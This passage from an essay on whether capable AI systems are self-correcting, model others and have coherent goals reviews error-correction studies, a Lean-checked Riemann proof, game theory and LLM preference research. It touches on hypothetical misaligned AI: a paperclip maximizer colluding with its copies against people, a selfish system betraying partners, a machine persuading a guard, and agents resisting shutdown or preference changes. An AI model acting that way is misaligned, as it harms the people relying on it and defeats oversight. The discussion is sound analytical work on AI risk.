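On SAT, the models almost never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answers to 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, which cancelled out most of the benefit. A reviewer that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will do about as much harm as good. In a word game with no clearly correct answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its initial clue on 99% of turns, and its score fell.

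A model may also fail to report a mistake it can recognize. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted false claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in models' earlier reasoning and asked the models to check it. They then presented each claim again in the same words, but labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it 93% of the time when it also appeared as a user's message. The best label raised the rate of explicit correction by at least 23 percentage points in ten of twelve settings.

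This shows that the models could check the claims, but not that relabelling makes them more competent. The models often ignored the planted mistake and reached the right answer anyway, so relabelling exposed errors without improving final answers. The experiment was also small, with 30 problems in each setting. One model trained to reason, gpt-oss-20B, already rejected 77% of the claims in its own reasoning, and relabelling made no significant difference.

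All these models could do useful work even though they could not reliably correct their own errors. But on a long task, uncorrected errors would accumulate, especially since models tend to be overconfident about their work. An external check is most valuable when a model cannot detect on its own whether it has succeeded.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has an unusually strict external check, because proofs can be written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. An author who left an average of one undetected mistake per million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of writing a proof that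 long without a mistake. But if a step does not follow, Lean rejects it and the author can try again.

The check works only if it tests the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Writing "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" makes the statement false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof. A slightly wrong statement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, since Lean would accept a valid proof of it and only someone who knew what the author meant could find the mistake.

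The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, on four grounds:

- Experts had already checked that the formal statement of the hypothesis, in Lean's standard library, was correct.
- Dozens of people had compiled the proof without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement.
- Several separate programs accepted every step.

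The last of these guards against mistakes in the checker itself. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents had recently found bugs in Lean's checker. A false proof could in principle exploit such a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that people use several checkers in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. This follows von Neumann's principle, except that the community required every checker to accept the proof, not just a majority. Breitner also supervised the building of a checker that has been proved never to accept a false proof. That guarantee does not cover bugs in the compiler that turns the checker into a working program, so he made a second version in another programming language.

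Outside mathematicians could repeat the process. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files, including one by an independently written checker, found no errors. The proof is therefore correct, and nobody has to trust the judgment of the AI that helped find it. Most work has no comparable check. A company's plan or a medical treatment can fail for reasons no one thought to test.

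The case also shows that external correction does not have to come from people. Programs checked the steps, although people had to confirm what the statement meant. A machine working against people's wishes would lose their help in finding its mistakes, but it could still use tests, measuring instruments and copies of itself.

### Errors of belief, means and goal

Whether something is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. Lean checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is worth proving. Any other check on a system's work also detects only errors by the standard it applies, so it matters which standard a competent system has to meet.

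Suppose a company builds a machine to make paperclips for its customers, but the machine's final goal turns out to be making as many paperclips as possible. It could make three kinds of error:

- **An error of belief.** The machine's records list a coil of aluminium wire as steel. The standard is how the world is.
- **An error of means.** The machine has accurate information but schedules its work so badly that half its equipment stands idle. The standard is its own goal.
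- **An error of goal.** The machine keeps making paperclips after it has filled every order. It departs from what the company wanted, but not from its own final goal.

The machine makes more paperclips if it corrects its wire records or schedule, but would make fewer if it corrected its goal. A test that counts only paperclips will therefore favour machines that correct their beliefs and methods, and will count a machine that changes its goal as a failure. Similarly, the arithmetic of long tasks shows that errors must be rare or repairable, but the task determines what counts as an error.

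A system may still drop many goals while pursuing its final one. If the paperclip machine plans to buy wire from one supplier and finds that the supplier has closed, it will choose another. This corrects an error about means, because buying from the first supplier was only an instrumental goal.

The same behaviour can involve different kinds of error in different systems. Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete old files, meaning only temporary ones, and it deletes ten years of accounts. If its final goal is to do what the user wants, it was mistaken about what the user wanted, and it has a reason to ask next time. If its final goal is to delete files, it has made no error by its own standard. Better error correction would make an assistant with the first goal safer, but it would help one with the second goal delete files more thoroughly.

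In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between calibration, how well a model's confidence and predictions match reality, and alignment, whether its behaviour follows human goals. They note that a model can accurately predict the results of an action without acting as people would prefer, and that improving calibration does not necessarily improve alignment, or vice versa.

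Some writers treat the ability to correct goals as part of intelligence. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) describes learning as a response to signals, such as wrong predictions and failures to reach a goal, that reveal errors in a system's beliefs and methods. It also requires a general intelligence to be able to change or delete its own objectives, because otherwise its search for errors would have a limit. This requirement builds on the physicist David Deutsch's view of knowledge as endless error correction, but it needs a separate argument, since a system can complete a million steps perfectly without questioning its goal.

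## Whether competence requires accurate models of other agents

The disks in Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle did not react to the system that moved them, but people and other machines form expectations about a system, help it or get in its way, and change their plans when it changes its own. A system that handles objects perfectly could therefore still fail among other agents if it can't predict them.

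### Prediction, belief and concern

A model that predicts another agent's behavior can be shallow. A cyclist who knows that a certain bus always stops at the library can predict that the driver will stop there without any beliefs about what the driver is thinking.

Attributing beliefs to people takes more than knowing the facts, because their beliefs can be false. Suppose Maria leaves her keys in a drawer, and her brother moves them to a shelf while she is out. Someone who considers only where the keys are will expect her to go to the shelf, so predicting that she will go to the drawer requires keeping track of what she believes.

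Neither ability involves concern for Maria, which means giving weight to how her life goes for its own sake. A burglar may know exactly when she will be out and where she thinks her keys are. The argument from traits supports a conclusion about goals only if modelling others accurately is linked to caring about them, or at least to treating them well.

### Winning without a model of the opponent

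In some games a player can do well with no information about the opponent. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors earns a point and a loss costs one. A player who picks among the three moves at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average against anyone. If both players do this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. As Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain, if a game has two players, one's gain is the other's loss and the rules favour neither, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average.

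However, an equilibrium player may miss a chance to win. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 points per round, while the equilibrium strategy averages zero. But always playing paper is risky, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

In poker, playing the equilibrium makes money because opponents make costly mistakes. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus learned six-player poker by playing against copies of itself, without records of human play, and did not adapt to its opponents' habits. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that it won 0.048 big blinds per hand, or $4.80 if the big blind, a compulsory bet, is $100. It beat elite professionals even though they had time to study its strategy. No theorem guaranteed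 this result, because the guarantee for equilibrium play covers only two-player games.

Pluribus had a general model of poker players. When it planned ahead, it allowed for each player using Pluribus's own precomputed strategy or one of three variants, which folded more often, called more often or raised more often. It had no information about which of these four strategies a particular opponent preferred.

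Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, tested a poker program that reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc, a very small version of poker, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand against deliberately weak players. A similar program that lacked the record and had trained only against versions of itself won about 0.5. Modelling the opponent therefore increased the winnings, but it was not necessary to win against these players.

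### Tasks that require a model

Equilibrium strategies lose their guarantee when players need to cooperate. Suppose two allies who cannot talk must each choose to attack a town from the north or the south. Each gets a point if they choose the same side and nothing otherwise. Both attacking from the north is an equilibrium, and so is both attacking from the south. An ally who follows the first gets nothing if the partner follows the second. Tossing a coin earns half a point on average whatever the partner does. If the partner chooses north 90% of the time, an agent that knows this can earn 0.9 points on average by choosing north.

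Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned a version without messages by playing only against itself. In a two-player variant, DORA beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78%. In the full game, one DORA playing against six copies of a program trained on human games scored 11%, below the 14.3% that equally good players would average. But one copy of that program scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA had learned to play well with partners that shared its habits, and other players did not share them. Even against six DORAs from a separate training run, a single DORA scored only 3% to 8%.

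In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program, Diplodocus, to seek high scores while staying close to a model of how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other player who played more than two games. All the players were anonymous, so the program's advantage came from information about people in general.

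Teaching, negotiation and persuasion often require a model of a particular person. A pupil who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has probably added the numerators and the denominators separately and needs to learn why that fails, while one who writes 4/6 has probably made a slip. A seller gains from knowing what a buyer can afford and what the buyer believes about rival offers.

Nayebi's result about memory applies here. If the right action depends on what someone has seen, a successful agent's memory must distinguish the cases, though it need not store the difference as a belief. An agent can also avoid the requirement when it can easily make many attempts. An advertiser can try a hundred slogans on a million people and keep the best without knowing why it works. Trial and error is less useful to a machine trying to persuade one guard to unlock a door, because it gets only a few attempts.

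### When each agent predicts the other

Prediction becomes circular when the other agent is also predicting. A goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker will choose, and the kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper will leave open. If either one anticipates the other's prediction, they will switch sides and make that prediction wrong.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why learning does not automatically give agents accurate models of each other. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability will come to predict accurately if the truth is among the hypotheses it started with. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies the other might be using. Ann works out her best strategy given her list, but it may not be on Bob's. If Bob adds it, his best strategy may change to one that isn't on Ann's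 list, and this can continue without end. For the guarantee of accurate prediction to apply to both, their lists must already contain the strategies that agents using those lists would choose.

They prove that idealized agents can start with such a set of hypotheses, which includes every universe a computer could simulate as well as universes containing agents like themselves. The agents share an oracle, an imaginary device that makes predictions even about agents that consult it. Some answers are random, which prevents the oracle from contradicting itself.

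These agents also predict their own actions as part of the world. AIXI, an ideal agent, instead treats its choices as coming from outside the world, the way a player's choices come from outside a video game. An agent that predicts itself can learn about others from its own choices, because similar agents tend to behave similarly.

This makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, where standard theory rules it out. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With one common set of scores, both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point whatever the other player does.

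Suppose a selfish agent assigns probability *q* to the other player being an exact copy of it. If it is a copy, both will make the same choice, so the agent gets one point more by cooperating than by defecting. Otherwise, it gets one point more by defecting. It should therefore cooperate if *q* is above one half.

Many philosophers reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that treats its choice as an outside intervention ignores evidence about the world it belongs to.

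They also consider two identical agents that play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are copies. The agents defect at first, but each matching move is evidence that they are copies. Suppose each begins with a 30% belief that the other is a copy. Once an unrelated player would have had only a 40% chance of defecting in every round so far, the belief rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 52%, and both begin to cooperate. If that chance never falls below 50%, the belief never exceeds about 46%, and they defect forever.

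The cooperation depends on similarity and involves no concern for the other player. A paperclip maximizer could cooperate with its copies while working against people, whom it would have no reason to regard as similar. The proofs also concern agents that no computer could run and that must all use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical versions of these agents would probably not meet the condition about hypotheses.

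### Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

Psychologists test belief attribution in children with stories like the one about Maria's keys. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), children develop the ability between the ages of four and six, and GPT-4 solved about as many of these problems as six-year-olds do.

But small changes to the stories caused models to make mistakes. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed such stories so that the person would no longer be mistaken, for instance by making the bag transparent, and models often still answered as if the person were mistaken. Later work traced many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, such as what people can see through a transparent bag, rather than to an inability to represent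 beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 models in which larger ones responded more to what a character knew.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solves theory-of-mind problems. One group of components tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieved the answer. The same pattern appeared when the story was about an outdated photograph instead of a person. So the model seems to treat Maria's belief about her keys much as it would an old photograph of the drawer. That is enough to predict where she will look, but it gives no reason to expect the model to be concerned for her.

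A system can also answer questions about other agents' beliefs without using the answers. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They found that many open models were good at predicting a partner but struggled to adapt, even when the partner followed a very simple rule.

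*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on the same tasks. Agents in a simulated house each had private information and could send only limited messages. One agent might have to tell another about an object in a room the other couldn't enter. The researchers excluded tasks that the agents could not complete even with all the information. The table gives average success rates for four of the seven models tested.

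| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The seven models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions, but none completed any hard task on all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues attributed 93% of a sample of failures to poor coordination, such as withholding information that a partner needed.

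The gap on the hard tasks exists partly because the program that wrote them worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly. Atkinson and colleagues' shopping model likewise made good choices before it could describe the preferences behind them. Reporting a belief and acting on it are separate skills, and a model may be better at either one.

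Telling models to think harder about each other may not help. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process images and text, running 200 trials on each. Instructions to reason about others' beliefs to a particular depth produced no reliable change in behaviour. Language models still do a lot of skilled work, probably because users usually say what they want. That work would be harder among people who were hiding something.

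### Understanding without concern

A nurse who notices that a patient is hiding her fear can reassure her, but a swindler who notices it can sell her a fake cure. Anyone making the argument from traits therefore needs some reason to think that understanding others tends to produce concern for them.

A partial test comes from research on people with psychopathic traits, who typically show little empathy and may manipulate others. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to identify what others think and feel, from affective empathy, which means sharing their feelings. Neither is quite the same as concern, since a person who shares someone's distress may still walk away.

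According to a common theory, people with psychopathy lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy, which would explain how they can charm and manipulate. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* supports this theory. Prisoners' scores on a standard psychopathy checklist were almost unrelated to how well they identified mental states from photographs of eyes. The correlation was 0.087, and chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about 21% of the time.

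Other evidence conflicts with the theory. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, slightly larger for affective empathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports that psychopathic traits in young people have little or no link to poor cognitive empathy in self-reports, but a stronger link in reports from parents or teachers.

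Some of the deficit may reflect what people attend to. In a brain-imaging experiment in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, people with psychopathy showed less activity than others in areas involved in empathy while watching videos of hands. The difference shrank when the researchers told them to empathize with the person in the video.

Understanding and concern may therefore go together to some extent in people, but the link is weak. People who care little about others may understand them less well on average, but the prisoners' results suggest that some of them are good at it, at least at the narrow skill of reading eyes. The link could also be weaker in AI, which has neither a human brain nor a human upbringing.

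### When self-interest leads to cooperation

A system without concern for others may still treat them well because it benefits from doing so. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player with no reason to think the other is similar will defect. Repeated play can change this. Suppose the other player cooperates until defected against, then defects forever, and each round has a probability *w* of being followed by another. The expected total score is 2/(1 − *w*) for always cooperating and 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*) for always defecting. Cooperation scores higher if *w* is above one half. At *w* = 0.9, it scores 20 points against 12 for defection, but at *w* = 0.2 it scores only 2.5 against 3.25.

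An accurate model of the other player can lead to cooperation or exploitation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small neural networks that sought only their own reward. They first trained an agent against many fixed strategies in games of 100 rounds, and it learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They then stopped its training and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, exploiting how it adapted to get its cooperation on unfair terms and take the larger share of the points. But when two extortionists trained against each other, their attempts to extort pushed both towards cooperation.

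Agents that trained against a mixture of learning agents and fixed strategies ended up cooperating. They defected instead when the researchers told them who their partners were or removed the fixed strategies. So cooperation depended on the agents having to infer what kind of partner they faced, and on their being able to influence each other.

Repeated dealings protect a weaker party only if it can punish defection. If it cannot retaliate and has to keep cooperating, the stronger party gets 3 points per round by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating, however long the game lasts. The stronger party may also be able to end the game. With *w* = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 20 points, so a selfish player would end the game if it could seize property worth 25 and never deal with its partner again. Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi would be in this position if it could replace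 everything that people did for it.

Cooperation can also break down when cheating goes unnoticed, or when both players know which round is the last. In the second case, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Accurate models of other agents help a selfish system recognize these situations, since it can predict who would notice a betrayal and who could do anything about it.

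## What coherence means and what it rules out

A selfish system deciding whether to betray a partner has to compare what it would gain with what it would lose, and it can't do this reliably if its preferences contradict each other. Many writers on AI risk therefore expect very capable systems to be coherent. Others expect systems to become less coherent as they become more capable. They disagree partly because "coherent" has at least three meanings.

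Preference coherence means a system's preferences fit together, for example by containing no cycles. Consistency across attempts means the system does the same thing each time it faces the same task. Goal stability means its goals stay the same over time.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. A machine that always picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea is consistent and stable, but its preferences are incoherent because they form a cycle. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random makes different moves from game to game but has a coherent preference for winning. A person who trains for the Olympics one year and enters a monastery the next may have coherent preferences on any given day but has no stable goal.

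### Money pumps

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap the option it has for one it prefers. It starts with A and 30 units.

1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one unit. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts and has 29 units left.
2. The trader offers B for C and one unit. The agent accepts and has 28 units.
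3. The trader offers A for B and one unit. The agent accepts and has 27 units.

The agent has A again but is three units poorer, and after ten rounds it has none left. Philosophers call this a money pump, though it can happen without a swindler. A machine with cyclic preferences about where to build its factory could use up all its fuel moving between three sites.

The agent loses out only if it cares about what it ends up with. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an airline could make the same claim about its passengers. Someone who flies to Rome and back has paid to return to where they started but doesn't feel cheated, because they wanted the trip.

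### What the utility axioms leave open

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it takes for preferences to fit together when outcomes are uncertain. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
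- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. This rules out cycles.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as the rest of the lottery is the same. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and cake to a coin toss between coffee and cake.
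- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if someone could assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0. The agent prefers the middle outcome to a lottery with a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of the worst, which has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of the best outcome rises to 70%, the lottery's expected utility rises to 7, and the agent prefers the lottery.

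The axioms do not determine what the outcomes are. The numbers 10, 6 and 0 could represent saving ten, six or no patients, or making ten, six or no paperclips. The nurse and the paperclip maximizer would then make matching choices and satisfy the axioms equally well. So even if every capable agent had to satisfy the axioms, such an agent could still want to save patients or to make paperclips.

The axioms rule out some ways of combining goals. Suppose an agent likes paperclips but will not accept any risk to a child for any number of them. It prefers a safe child and a million paperclips to a safe child and no paperclips, and prefers either to a harmed child. Continuity requires it to accept some small risk of harm to the child in return for the million paperclips. This agent refuses every such risk, so it cannot be described as maximizing the expected value of a utility function. But an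 agent that satisfies the axioms can behave in almost the same way if it gives the child's safety an enormous weight.

### Whether capable agents must satisfy the axioms

Writers on AI safety have often said that certain "coherence theorems" show that capable agents will maximize expected utility. They argue that an agent that doesn't do so is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none, and that an advanced agent would avoid such strategies.

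The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

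Thornley thinks Completeness is the weak point. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, which violates Completeness.

A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg. After both trades, it has lost a dollar. But its preferences don't require it to make either trade. Thornley suggests that it could adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second trade without going against any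 of its preferences.

The policy would protect the agent with cyclic preferences only by making it act against one of them. After swapping A for C, the agent would have to refuse B, because it has turned down A and prefers A to B, even though it also prefers B to C. Thornley's proof that the policy never makes agents act against their preferences assumes that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent can foresee the trades.

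The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. Thornley notes that Gustafsson assumes Completeness in his arguments for the other three, so those arguments do not apply to agents with preferential gaps.

*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay responding to this kind of proposal, argues that agents with preferential gaps would benefit from closing them. In its example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through those two swaps, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

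They can do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto. If they set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain, and when neither uses his veto, the pair behaves like a single agent with complete preferences. The essay concludes that a system with preferential gaps has a reason to commit to more complete preferences, but it presents this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous proof.

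The result depends on the rule that the pair never accept a trade without a clear preference for it. An agent with preferential gaps could instead accept anchovy in place of mushroom, then pepperoni in place of anchovy, and use Thornley's policy to avoid trading back to mushroom. So the example shows that some agents would gain by completing their preferences, but not that all capable agents must do so.

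The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build machines that people can shut down. An agent with a suitable preferential gap between early and late shutdown might have no reason to resist being shut down. If capable agents tend to close such gaps, this safeguard could disappear.

Neither side's argument limits what an agent wants. Developers who reward an AI for results will also tend to train away cyclical behaviour that wastes resources, and this practical argument against cycles doesn't depend on a theorem.

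### Utility functions over whole histories

A second dispute is about whether we can predict anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximizes expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes the AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So a system can maximize a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

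The utility function is easy to construct. For a robot that twitches at random all day, the function can assign 1 to the exact history in which it made those movements and 0 to every other history, so the robot achieves the highest possible utility. The same method works for the money pump if the function assigns the highest utility to the history in which the agent trades in circles and goes broke.

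Claiming that an agent is coherent rules out behaviour only if the claim also limits what the agent's utility can depend on. For example, if the agent cares only about how many units it has at the end, giving up units to end up back where it started is a mistake. According to the comment on Shah's argument, the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* similarly argues that an agent does best by whatever it cares about if it values those things consistently, so an agent that roughly pursues some outcome has a reason to remove its inconsistencies. Removing them would make a muddled paperclip maximizer better at making paperclips, but it would not give a twitching robot a reason to want paperclips.

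### Whether preferences become more coherent with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring an answer of A or B. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and calculated how often each model chose each outcome.

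Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles. The largest produced cycles in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that chose at random. The researchers also fitted a utility model that gave each outcome an average utility and some random variation, and it predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

Larger models' choices between lotteries also fit expected utility more closely. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

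Some of the preferences were disturbing. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. More reassuringly, larger models tended to choose against outcomes that gave AIs coercive power.

As models became more capable, their preferences became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this happened mostly because the models' training data overlapped, rather than because intelligence leads to particular values. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations it wasn't trained on. So training can change at least some of a model's preferences.

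The study provides less evidence about whether goals stay the same over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversing preferences they held strongly. This measures models' attitudes to change, not whether their preferences change, and Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that current models actively resist such change.

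### Later challenges

Forcing a model to choose may create preferences that it would not otherwise express. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. When the scale included a neutral option, the model chose "No preference" every time. When the researchers removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

The neutral answers don't settle what GPT-4o would do if it had to choose, because developers train models to say that all lives have equal value. But a ranking from forced choices might only reflect how the model breaks ties. Varying the number of lives helps to distinguish tie-breaking from a stronger preference, much as adding a dollar distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. A model that only broke ties by nationality would still save ten people instead of one. The ten-to-one exchange rate suggests more than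 tie-breaking, although it comes from curves fitted to many choices and not from a direct choice between one life and ten.

A model may also have more than one set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compare a model to a group of voters. Suppose a model answers each question using a ranking chosen at random from A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each ranking is coherent, but the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

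The researchers tested seven open-weight models on four kinds of comparison: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a model had one ranking and its answers varied only because of random noise, then whenever it usually chose A over B and B over C, it would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. All the models broke this rule significantly often, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

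This is compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the rule is stricter than a ban on cycles. A model that chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, would break the rule even though its usual choices contained no cycle. Chawla and colleagues also tested fairly small models, and some of these fitted a single ranking on some tasks. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had effectively one ranking, while gpt-oss-20B had nearly four.

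However, several rankings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. More than one ranking was also needed to explain some models' answers about city populations, where patchy knowledge is a more likely cause than conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues say that the models behave as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about the internal mechanism.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had chosen, so the choices had consequences for the model. More capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this correlation came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks,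 and the correlation for professional tasks was too weak to distinguish from chance. They also cite another 2026 study of models' actual choices that found only moderate coherence.

Many of the preferences were odd and had no obvious source in training. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious. They avoided real estate work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred abstract, reflective questions to the practical ones people usually ask. These preferences are fairly harmless, but developers did not set out to create them.

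Coherent choices also do not show that a model will work to get what it chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a utility function to the choices of each of seven models. These functions predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

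Judges compared the results without seeing the promised outcome. The table shows the share of comparisons won by work written under each condition, excluding ties.

| Condition | Compared with | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | No encouragement | 76.8% |
| Sponsor would fund something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

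The result for preferred outcomes was no better than chance. The models could do better work, since encouragement improved it, and they responded somewhat to the sponsor, since harmful causes made their work worse. They may not have believed the competition was real, so the result does not prove that their preferences never motivate them. But it is a reason not to treat a model's coherent ranking of outcomes as its final goals.

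### Systematic and random errors

Researchers study consistency across attempts by testing whether a model fails in the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from that average.

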